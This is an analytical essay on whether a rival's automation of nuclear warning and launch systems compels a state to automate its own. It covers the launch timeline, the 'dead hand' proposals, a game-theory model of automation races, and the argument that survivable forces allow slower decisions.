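# Whether a rival's automation of nuclear warning and launch forces a state to automate its own

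## The steps from warning to launch, and which of them machines can take

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and radio links that a nuclear-armed state uses to learn that it is under attack and order a reply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that the American version has some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Machines have done part of the work since the 1950s. The dispute now is over how much more they should do, and whether a state has any choice once a rival has automated. Russia keeps a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, for ordering retaliation, and China is building forces meant to fire before an incoming strike lands. Some strategists hold that such moves oblige the United States to automate in reply, or will drag it into doing so. Others hold that a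 state whose weapons would survive a first strike can take its time whatever its rivals do.

Nuclear automation here means using machines for any step from warning to launch: detecting an attack, assessing it, choosing a response or transmitting the order. All these steps are subject to a long-standing requirement that nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, calls this the "always/never rule" in a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*). Measures that help meet one half of the rule can undermine the other. Giving more officers launch authority makes it more likely that an order gets out in wartime, but it also adds people who could launch by mistake. An extra lock on a warhead prevents theft but could fail when a real order arrives. Automation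 can make either half of the rule easier or harder to meet.

### A nuclear alert, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would answer a Russian missile attack if the president chose to fire before the warheads arrived. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, and became a persistent critic of the quick-launch posture, so his time estimates come from an insider who opposed that posture. Most of the early work falls to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces.

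| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres | No one; the sensors work by themselves |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call in advisers | The same commands |
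| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | The commander recommends |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight | Warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president alone |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity with codes | The president; the Pentagon war room checks the codes |
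| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order | War room staff |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, set targets and unlock the missiles | Launch crews |
| 22–27 | Silo missiles fire | |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate | |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire | |

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the Congressional Research Service estimates about half that for one from a submarine near the American coast. Estimates of the president's share differ. In The Japan Times (2017), Blair put it at 10 minutes at most, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think it would be less. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. These figures are closer than they look, because in Blair's sequence the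 president starts deliberating at minute 10, while the radars are still confirming the attack. A president who waited until confirmation was complete at minute 15 would have two minutes left. A submarine-launched warhead that arrives at minute 15 would land before this sequence ends. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, in which case even the fastest assessment software would have nothing to assess.

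Machines already do most of the work in the early steps. Hays recounts that automated processing has filtered radar returns since the first missile-warning radars, and that software has picked out the heat of missile plumes in satellite data since the 1970s. Computers also predict where the warheads will fall. Rule-based AI, which follows instructions a programmer wrote, merges warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists. Newer software that learns from examples could go further, for instance in telling a launch from space debris or a solar reflection.

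Officers still judge whether an attack is real. Under American procedure, they look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. They have good reason to check, because a training tape at NORAD in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 each produced a false warning of Soviet attack, and American forces went to a higher state of alert both times.

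Machines do much less in the middle of the sequence. The president needs no one's agreement to order a launch, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule him. Officers bring him a book of prepared strikes, and Strategic Command can draft alternatives if time allows. Software could draft them faster, estimate their consequences or simulate how the adversary would respond. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" there, with a human in the loop for every action critical to the president's decision. Congress had already stated as policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential order.

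After the decision, the war room turns the president's choice into a coded message about half the length of a tweet. Radio, satellite and airborne relays carry it over several paths at once, and software could learn to route it around jamming or damage. Crews then authenticate the message under a two-person rule, and electronic locks on most warheads stay shut without the right codes. Since the crews follow a fixed procedure and decide little, a machine could plausibly do their part. The argument for keeping them is that the weapons must never be used by accident or without authorization. But people make mistakes here too, and Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

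### Launching on warning and riding out an attack

This timetable assumes that the reply must be launched before the attack lands. Firing on sensor evidence before the warheads arrive is called launch on warning. American officials call their own version launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified records, but Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a reply after the first detonations. The alternative to launching early is to ride out the attack, which means waiting until the warheads have landed and the facts are known before deciding on a reply.

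Riding out an attack makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear strike. That requires a survivable force, meaning weapons that an attacker cannot expect to destroy before their owner uses them. The flight time of a missile sets a deadline for the decision only if waiting would leave the state unable to retaliate. If enough weapons will survive, the attacker faces devastating punishment whether the order goes out at minute 17 or a day later, and a leader who waits learns whether the warning was true and how large the attack was. The Council on Foreign Relations lists more time and a lower risk of retaliating against a false alarm as the gains from waiting, while noting that any nuclear detonation on American territory would be catastrophic. Launching early does not stop warheads already in the air,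 however, so if the warning is true, that catastrophe comes under either policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, contrasts the minutes leaders have under launch on warning with the days or weeks they may have in other circumstances (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

Early launch is tempting because silos are vulnerable. A silo does not move, the other side knows where it is, and an accurate enough warhead destroys the missile inside unless it has already been launched. In 1970, when new Soviet missiles seemed likely to put Minuteman at risk, Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation to the arms talks with Moscow, saw three possible responses: acquire a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis,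 yet he conceded that the United States could "be forced" into it. This is an early form of the argument that a rival's conduct can compel a faster posture, but the pressure came from the vulnerability of the silos, not from Soviet automation. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, had said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive.

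The Carter administration added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected that warning systems were not good enough and that American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos". The Defense Department replied that the option strengthened deterrence, since Soviet planners would have less reason to attack if they could not count on destroying Minuteman missiles in their silos. Ronald Reagan later took a middle position, directing that the United States not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but leave Moscow uncertain, and American policy has kept that ambiguity.

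A missile submarine on patrol creates no such temptation, because the attacker does not know where it is. Even in Blair's hurried sequence, the submarines begin to fire after the first Russian warheads have detonated. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* builds its case on this point. It argues that the rushed timeline dates from the Cold War and was meant to save the silo missiles, and that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from land because most deployed American weapons are now on submarines.

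When a state plans to ride out an attack before retaliating, the order to fire is more vulnerable than the weapons. Surviving submarines are useless if everyone with the authority to use them is dead or the order cannot reach them. An attack meant to prevent the order, by killing leaders or cutting their links to the forces, is called decapitation. The Congressional Research Service ranks damage to the command system above damage to the weapons as a reason a president might want to fire before incoming missiles land. So even a state with an invulnerable submarine fleet may feel pressure to launch quickly, because it could lose the ability to give the order.

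States have several ways to prepare for the loss of their leaders or communications. The United States has airborne command posts, and if the ground centres are gone, the general or admiral aboard may direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. Pre-delegation gives lower commanders advance authority to launch in stated circumstances. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communication with London has ceased. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent. A dead hand relies more on machinery to send a retaliatory launch order, or pass down the authority for one, if the leaders are dead or cut off.

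### Four kinds of automation

Writers on the subject use "automation" for four rather different things, and an argument for one can easily turn into an argument for another.

Faster warning, which covers detection and assessment, could give the president more time to decide. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses, at least with the rule-based software already in service. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang call it premature to rely on learning software for pattern analysis in early warning. There is very little real data on nuclear operations, so developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and it might then treat a quirk of the simulations as a sign of war. The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds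 of software, a distinction the term "AI" can obscure.

Advice to the decider covers the options and forecasts that reach the president and his commanders. The workshop put planning, targeting and decision support in the higher-risk group. People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, and some participants feared that ready-made analysis would hurry leaders instead of giving them time. Shanahan worries about advice that nobody recognises as a machine's. Software in an ordinary intelligence system, outside nuclear command, can shape the information a president acts on, and he may never learn that it did. Keeping a human in the loop does not solve this problem, because the human can still be misled.

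Automatic or delegated launch covers the choice and the order itself. It includes a machine that fires, a machine that passes the authority to a surviving officer, and an officer who had the authority all along. The last two are less alarming because a person still decides, but all three take the decision away from the head of state. Hays places machine-directed strikes without human authorisation in his highest category of risk. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a non-binding agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This reluctance is much older than modern AI. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, concluded that a "fire on warning" doctrine was the best military answer to one kind of Soviet missile attack but was "politically unacceptable".

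Machine tracking of an opponent's weapons could put the opponent under pressure to launch quickly. It is therefore part of the dispute, even though it is not a step in a state's own launch sequence and falls outside the strict meaning of nuclear automation. A state whose weapons can survive an attack can wait until afterwards to decide whether to retaliate. Software that could reliably find mobile launchers or submarines would make them vulnerable, much as silos are, and the state would again have to decide before the attack landed. Shanahan regards this as especially destabilising. Klare and Liang expect mobile launchers to become vulnerable well before submarines do, because the sensors needed to see through the ocean are still immature.

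The claim that a rival's automation compels a state to automate is incomplete unless we know what creates the pressure and which step the state must automate. The pressure might come from a shorter time to decide, the loss of weapons or links needed for a second strike, or a threat that becomes more believable when a machine would carry it out. Exposed silos give a state a reason to want faster warning, but not to let a machine choose the response. A state that fears decapitation has a reason to arrange for orders to go out without its leaders, and better satellites would not meet that need.

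## The case that a rival's automation compels a reply

Two groups of writers think that one state's automation can push another into automating. One group wants the United States to let machines choose and order a nuclear response, because it expects the president to have too little time to do so. The other considers automation dangerous and fears that competition will bring it about anyway, mostly through poorly tested warning and advice software.

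### A response chosen in advance

The best-known American case for automating is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. Lowther taught nuclear command courses for the US Air Force at the time. Air University, the Air Force's academic institution, reposted the article and identified McGiffin as an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

Lowther and McGiffin begin with what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to minutes, yet American officials remained confident that a president could act in time. Lowther and McGiffin think Russia's newest weapons will end that confidence. These include the Kh-102, a stealthy cruise missile; Poseidon, an underwater drone; and Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that is launched on an ordinary missile and then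 manoeuvres through the atmosphere at many times the speed of sound. They quote an engineer at RAND, a research organisation, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. On Blair's timetable, such a missile would land before anyone had briefed the president.

Deterrence depends on an adversary expecting the United States to detect a launch, decide on a reply and get the order out. If Russian planners came to think that a first wave of cruise missiles could wreck the command system before the president acted, the American weapons would still exist, but the threat to use them would be less believable. Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in advance which response should follow which attack. Software would then detect the attack, judge which of the approved responses fitted it and send the order.

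The proposal therefore covers every step from warning to launch. It goes further than the phrase "dead hand" suggests, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons even if the president were alive and reachable. As Matt Field noted in *Strangelove redux* (2019), it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other solutions. One was to build forces robust enough to absorb a surprise attack and decide how to respond afterwards. Their example was putting new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in the existing silos, which would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. This approach would also mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to both the arsenal and its command links.

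Another was pre-emption, which would combine better intelligence on an enemy's preparations with a policy of striking first once an attack looked imminent. They called this contrary to American values, though perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society. The last was to put Russia and China under the same time pressure, for instance with nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, until they agreed to negotiate. They credited similar pressure with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They worried that a single refusal, for example from China, would make arms control impossible and start a race for first-strike dominance.

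They rejected none of these options outright, and they acknowledged weaknesses in the fourth, the automated system. Nobody can train a program on thousands of nuclear wars, as engineers did with games of Go. They expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and wrote that the choice among the options was not their primary concern. Their complaint about American deaths under the first option also applies to the automated system, since a quick launch does not stop the incoming warheads. Automation saves those lives only if it makes an attack less likely, so the whole case depends on deterrence.

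### The objections, and Lowther's answer

A month later Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed both the premise and the remedy in *Whither Skynet?* He objects to software that makes decisions but not to software that sorts intelligence. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963. In the meantime American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade an island from which, on this evidence, the Soviet Union could have struck both the invaders and the American mainland. O'Brien thinks software that connected such reports at once would make crises safer.

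O'Brien examines the premise one Russian weapon at a time. Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so leaders would have more warning, although they would not know exactly where it would land. Poseidon attacks coasts, so it could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and it would struggle to get close to Washington. It could hit submarine bases, but some missile submarines are always at sea. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do threaten Washington, but O'Brien doubts that this danger has grown since the Cold War, when potentially dozens of attack submarines could have launched them. He thinks the new weapons are meant to get past American missile defences, which is how Vladimir Putin has publicly described them.

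Cruise missiles are the hardest case for both sides. The threat is old, as O'Brien's history shows, though it can still be serious. But if the sensors miss a stealthy missile, as Blair expects, an automated system could respond only after the first detonations. Its ability to survive them would then matter much more than its speed.

O'Brien objects to automation mainly because the data would be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy would have every reason to flood American sensors with false information, and once the war began, it would attack the sensors and their communication links. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every stone. People cope with ambiguity to some degree, but automated systems had struggled even with clear data. Engineers could make the software more tolerant of missing or contradictory reports, but O'Brien argues that it might then do no better than the people it replaced.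 He also holds that nobody can hold a computer accountable for millions of deaths. He proposes cheaper ways to protect the launch order: mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure, letters of last resort on submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the next Air Force One to keep the president aloft for longer.

Lowther (2019) replied to the critics in October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He said that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw readers in, and that AI was one of four alternatives. He disagreed with those who saw no substantial threat in the new weapons, but he did not answer the point about Avangard's flight time. He put more weight on the survival of the command system. American planners distinguish a "thick line", the full peacetime network, from a "thin line", the smaller part meant to survive an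 attack. Lowther feared that both would fail before leaders could evaluate the strike, work through their options and send an order. This argument is better than the one about missile speeds because it does not depend on any particular weapon. It also supports spending on sturdier communications, as O'Brien's alternatives would.

Lowther complained that sceptics expect perfect reliability from machines but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and defer to the group. He wrote that the United States has avoided nuclear disaster by adding layers of protection, and that any AI would need the same. He also expected the technology to improve quickly, as rocketry had before the first moon landing. Neither point fully answers O'Brien's objection. Layers help against random faults, but O'Brien was worried about an enemy deliberately deceiving the system.

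### The 2024 design

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in 2024, after China had begun rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal and Russia had invaded Ukraine and repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons. Their proposal in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, is much more definite than the one in their 2019 article.

Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would work through a comprehensive set of scenarios with advisers in peacetime, after an election. In each scenario an adversary strikes first. The president would choose a response to each, and staff would enter the choices into the system. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to the Rational Behavior Model, a design from the Naval Postgraduate School for unmanned vessels. In that model, AI helps interpret sensor data, while the top-level decisions come from a plan that people wrote beforehand.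 They say they oppose using artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities of its own.

The system would run in one of two modes.

| Step | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing the attack | Algorithms process the warning data, and people step in if the algorithms disagree | The same |
| Choosing a response | Software shows the president the prepared response closest to the attack, and he decides | Software matches the attack to the closest prepared response |
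| Ordering it | The president gives the order | The system authorises the response itself |

In a nuclear crisis, the president could switch the system from manual to automatic and tell the adversary. The adversary would then know that any strike would bring a reply, whatever happened to the president and even if he lost his nerve. Lowther and McGiffin hope that this would encourage restraint. Later contributors to War on the Rocks cite their proposal as defensive but add that a state could also use such a system to support offensive aims.

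The peacetime session is the most persuasive part. By their account, presidents do not take part in the command system's regular exercises, so a president would first face the decision during a real attack, on his way to a bunker or an aircraft. A president who had already thought through the main cases would probably choose better. But he could get that benefit from rehearsal alone, or from rehearsal plus the manual mode, in which he still gives the order. The automatic mode needs a separate justification, and the only one offered is its effect on the adversary.

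Lowther and McGiffin maintain that the design gives AI no authority to decide. That holds for the list of responses, which the president chooses in advance, but is doubtful for the matching of an attack to a response. Suppose the president has prepared one response to a single warhead and another to several hundred, and ten warheads appear. The programmers' measure of closeness would then determine whether the reply was limited or massive. The same problem weakens the design as an answer to O'Brien on accountability. A president can be held accountable for the responses he picked, but he has not judged that this particular attack is real or that it belongs in the category it was matched to.

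To guard against error, Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of differing design perform each function in which AI plays a part. All of them would have to reach the same assessment before the data moved forward, and a person would have to intervene if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin liken this to the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every slice has holes but an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

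How much safety this adds depends on whether the algorithms make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of three programs wrongly reports an attack in one hard case out of 100. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one hard case out of a million. If half of each program's errors instead come from a shared cause, such as a fault in the satellite feed or a gap in the simulated attacks used to train all three, they will be wrong together in about one out of 200. Lowther and McGiffin would keep the existing requirement for confirmation by two kinds of sensor, which removes some of the shared causes, but an enemy who fed false data to both kinds would again give the programs a shared cause of error.

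A stricter test for agreement among the three programs makes a false launch less likely but a late or missing response more likely, which is the tradeoff in the always/never rule. If each program misses one real attack in 20, independently of the others, at least one of the three will miss the attack in about 14 of every 100 real attacks. People would then have to decide whether the attack was real with some of their few minutes already gone.

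### How much of this rests on what rivals have automated

Very little of the case for automating the American system rests on a rival's automation. The 2019 article lists "weaponized artificial intelligence" with hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles as a reason the system may be too slow, but it explains only how the missiles would reduce a president's time to decide. It cites Perimeter as a precedent, showing that a nuclear power has built something similar. The 2024 article blames new types of weapons and their number, and adds North Korea to Russia and China. A larger arsenal lets an attacker aim at more silos and command posts at once, but it does not shorten the warheads' flight time.

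Lowther and McGiffin's argument depends mostly on Russia's missiles, not on Perimeter, its dead hand system. If Russia dismantled Perimeter but kept the missiles, the argument would lose an example but keep its premise. They also give a reason to think that a rival's dead hand reduces the pressure to automate in reply. They say Perimeter may have let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, confident that retaliation would follow their deaths. Leaders with that confidence have less reason to fire early on an uncertain warning.

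The plainest claim that rivals can compel American automation is in Lowther's October article. He predicted that competition with Russia and China, "unencumbered by Western values", might force the United States to adopt technologies that its current leaders confidently rule out, because "fear and self-interest trump morality". He thought it critical to field useful military AI before Russia and China did. He was forecasting how governments behave under pressure, and he did not say which step a rival might automate or how that would harm a slower United States. Writers who fear automation have explained the mechanism more fully.

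### How competition could wear away human control

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued in *Killer Apps* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019) that each country faces less danger from falling behind in AI than from a perceived race that prompts everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He was writing about AI in general, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), applies much the same reasoning to nuclear forces. Together, the two works describe a race to the bottom, in which each side accepts less safety or less human control for fear that the other will.

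The case begins with uncertainty, because satellites can photograph a rival's silos but cannot count its algorithms. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre notes how hard it is to tally AI systems or even the money spent on them. He denies that there is an AI arms race in the usual sense, since one estimate put American military AI research at about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget in fiscal 2020. He sees instead a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this situation in 1978. A state that cannot see what its rival's software does has to guess, and a cautious military planner will assume that the software is more capable rather than less.

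Uncertainty then adds to the fear of being left behind. Su and colleagues write that this fear may push a state to put more automation and AI into its nuclear forces, especially if it doubts that its weapons would survive an attack by a more advanced opponent. They identify a related fear of false negatives, which are attacks that the warning system misses. Officers who worry about a fast or stealthy strike may want more software, sooner, to catch it. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, expressed the general fear when he asked, in a remark quoted by Scharre, how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, "even if they're bad".

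The evidence for this second step is thinner than the reasoning. Su and colleagues treat Washington's withdrawal in 2025 of recent restrictions on AI as a sign of American concern about China. They cite Commerce Department measures on the spread of AI technology and on chip exports, and concede that the change does not necessarily affect nuclear forces. Their more striking example is from May 2025, when India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan and one strike hit an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI, which is reasonable for detection and assessment. But the pressure came mainly from the missile's speed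 and the short distance. Although the missile had AI-based guidance, Pakistan would have had just as little time if a human had steered it.

A state that fears for its deterrent can automate, but it can also build more silos, make its missiles mobile or adopt a launch-on-warning posture. Pakistan, for example, has worked on missiles that carry several warheads each, in part to get past India's improving missile defences.

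The third step is shorter testing. Learning software fails in ways that are hard to foresee, and careful testing takes time that a worried government may not think it has. Scharre's most concrete case is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The case shows that a military will cut tests even on an aircraft it knows carries people. It is weaker evidence about races, since the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and Scharre reports no foreign competitor. If a budget deadline is enough to shorten testing, fear of an enemy ought to be too. But the same article describes strong institutional pressure on militaries to field robust equipment, and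 that pressure should be strongest in nuclear command.

In the last step, advisory tools come to determine the decision. This can happen without any government choosing it, because the president and his commanders keep their formal authority. The cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output. Su and colleagues warn that over time people may mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had told researchers that they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards remembered corroborating evidence that had never existed.

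This last step is why promises to keep humans in charge of launch do not settle the matter. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, forecasts that governments are unlikely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. But it also says AI may already be raising the risk that people decide to go to war, through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Su and colleagues find broad agreement among states that humans should control nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions that covers. They add that governments may revise their positions as their strategic priorities change. States could therefore race to automate warning and advice while all of them kept their promises about the launch order.

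### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two governments might each act sensibly and both end up worse off. States A and B each decide whether to keep people in charge of assessing an attack and choosing the response, or to automate those steps with software rushed into service. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

- A state that automates while the other does not gains an advantage worth 3 points, and the slower state loses 3.
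- If both automate, the advantages cancel.
- Every rushed system might set off an accidental war, which would hurt both countries, so each such system costs each state 2 points.

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A automates** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. If B automates, A gets −4 by automating and −5 by holding back. Automating is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore automate and get −4 each, although both would have had 0 if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

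In this version, B's automation does not compel A to automate, since A would have done so anyway for the advantage. The game fits the idea of compulsion better if the gain from being ahead falls from 3 points to 1 and the loss from being behind stays at 3. A then has no reason to go first, because automating against a human-run rival brings 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than 0. But if B has automated, A still does better by automating (−4) than by holding back (−5). Each state would therefore automate if it thought the other had, but not if it were sure the other would hold back.

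A's choice now depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B has automated. Holding back is worth −5*p* to A on average and automating is worth −1 − 3*p*, so automating is better once *p* is greater than one half. If the loss from being behind is 5 points instead of 3, the threshold falls to one quarter. A state that badly fears being left behind will then automate if it sees a one-in-three chance that its rival has done so, even if the rival has not, and so uncertainty about software can start a race that neither side wants.

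The two versions call for different remedies. In the first, each side would be tempted to cheat even if it believed the other's promise, so an agreement would need inspection, and software is hard to inspect. In the second, reassurance is enough, because *p* falls and both sides can hold back if each can show that people still assess attacks and choose responses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* contains proposals of both kinds. It recommends that the major nuclear powers formally commit to keeping effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

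Both versions assume that the side that automates gains at the other's expense. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on rivalry between states, says that competition produces this kind of race when actors know that their competitors may reap the benefits of deploying first. In the game, a state should answer a rival's automation with its own only if the loss from being behind (3 points) is larger than the extra danger from its own rushed system (2 points). If that loss were 1 point, the state would do better to hold back, even when the rival has already automated. A state might still buy better warning software to help its own officers, but the rival would not have forced that choice.

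The assumption holds for stock traders, because a trader who is slower than the competition loses the deal. Scharre compares military competition in speed with high-frequency trading, in which programs deal in milliseconds and have contributed to sudden "flash crashes". A regulator can halt the market when prices move too quickly, but states have no regulator above them. A nuclear-armed state that keeps people in charge, however, loses by being slower only if its weapons are destroyed while its officers are still checking, an order never gets out, or it makes a concession in a crisis to an opponent whose machine seemed more likely to fire. If none of these would happen, its rival gains nothing by automating, and both entries of 3 points in the game should be zero.

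## The case that survivable forces let a state stay slow

In the game just described, the slower state loses 3 points when its rival automates. Since the 1950s, some strategists have argued that a state can avoid most of that loss by building weapons that can survive an attack. If enough survive, neither state gains by acting faster. A rival that cuts its reaction time to seconds then leaves its own leaders less time to catch a mistake.

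### Striking second

Albert Wohlstetter of RAND set out the core of this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. He thought that the shock of the launch had nearly worn off and that Western governments had returned to their old assumptions, and he attacked the belief that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. As The Defense Post (2024) recounts, he argued that Soviet leaders might choose war deliberately in a crisis, and that their estimate of the risk would depend partly on how vulnerable American forces were. A force open to surprise attack would tempt them, however large it was. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. The first priority was therefore to protect the force and its ability to retaliate. According to an editor's note in Air & Space Forces Magazine's reprint of the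 paper, a country should rely on the weapons it would have left after an attack, not the weapons it has.

The economist Thomas Schelling later said that Wohlstetter's paper had profoundly influenced him, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. In 1960 Schelling called a nuclear balance stable only if neither side could disarm the other by attacking first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published the same year, he argued that accidents do not cause wars, because someone must still decide to fire. Preventing an accidental war therefore means constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. A survivable force helps constrain the decision to fire because it gives the person deciding a reason to wait.

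A small calculation shows how strong that reason is. Suppose that a warning arrives and a leader thinks the attack is real with probability *q*. If it is real, waiting costs *M*, the value of the weapons and links that the incoming warheads will destroy. If it is false, firing costs *F*, the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing early is the better bet only if *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which means that *q* must be greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The answers vary widely with *M*:

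- A state that would lose almost its whole arsenal by waiting might put *M* at four times *F*. It should fire once it thinks an attack more than 20 per cent likely.
- If *M* equals *F*, it should fire above 50 per cent.
- If nearly everything survives and *M* is only one ninety-ninth of *F*, it should fire above 99 per cent.
- If waiting costs nothing, no warning justifies firing early.

In this calculation, a rival's software matters only if it raises *M*, for instance by finding more of the state's weapons. A dead hand that guarantees the rival's own retaliation does not raise *M*. The rival's false alarms would still endanger everyone, but faster American software would not prevent them. The calculation begins when the alarm sounds, so it cannot show whether a reputation for firing early would have prevented the attack. The Defense Department made that claim for launch under attack in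 the 1970s.

### Horowitz's prediction

Wohlstetter's argument was about what a state should build. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) used the same reasoning to predict which states would automate. By automation they mostly meant rule-based software, because they thought machine-learning systems were too immature to be used in nuclear operations without human control.

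Horowitz and colleagues base their prediction on a trade-off, since a warning system that misses fewer attacks usually raises more false alarms. A state that could retaliate after a missed attack has less to fear from a miss, so it has less reason to accept the false alarms. A state that expects one missed attack to disarm it will accept more risk. Horowitz and colleagues listed steps such a state might take: automate early warning to react faster, let software select some targets, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, or adopt a more automatic launch posture. They did not expect it to take all of these steps together.

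They expected most nuclear powers to add little automation to warning and command, because those powers know that people over-trust machines. They thought some states might add more, either to reduce false alarms by combining people and software or because they feared losing their second-strike capability. They also thought it possible, though less likely, that a risk-tolerant government would automate because it believed this would help it control escalation.

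Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had spent two years in the Pentagon running an office on emerging capabilities, returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) and extended the claim to modern AI. He wrote that, all else being equal, the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second strike, the less likely it appears to be to adopt AI in dangerous ways, meaning uses that raise the chance of escalation "at machine speed".

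The prediction concerns only risky uses of AI, where a state accepts less reliability in return for speed or endurance. A confident state might still adopt a great deal of AI, for example to help officers recognise a launch sooner, giving the president more time to think. The prediction also concerns a state's confidence in its forces, which may differ from how likely they are to survive an attack.

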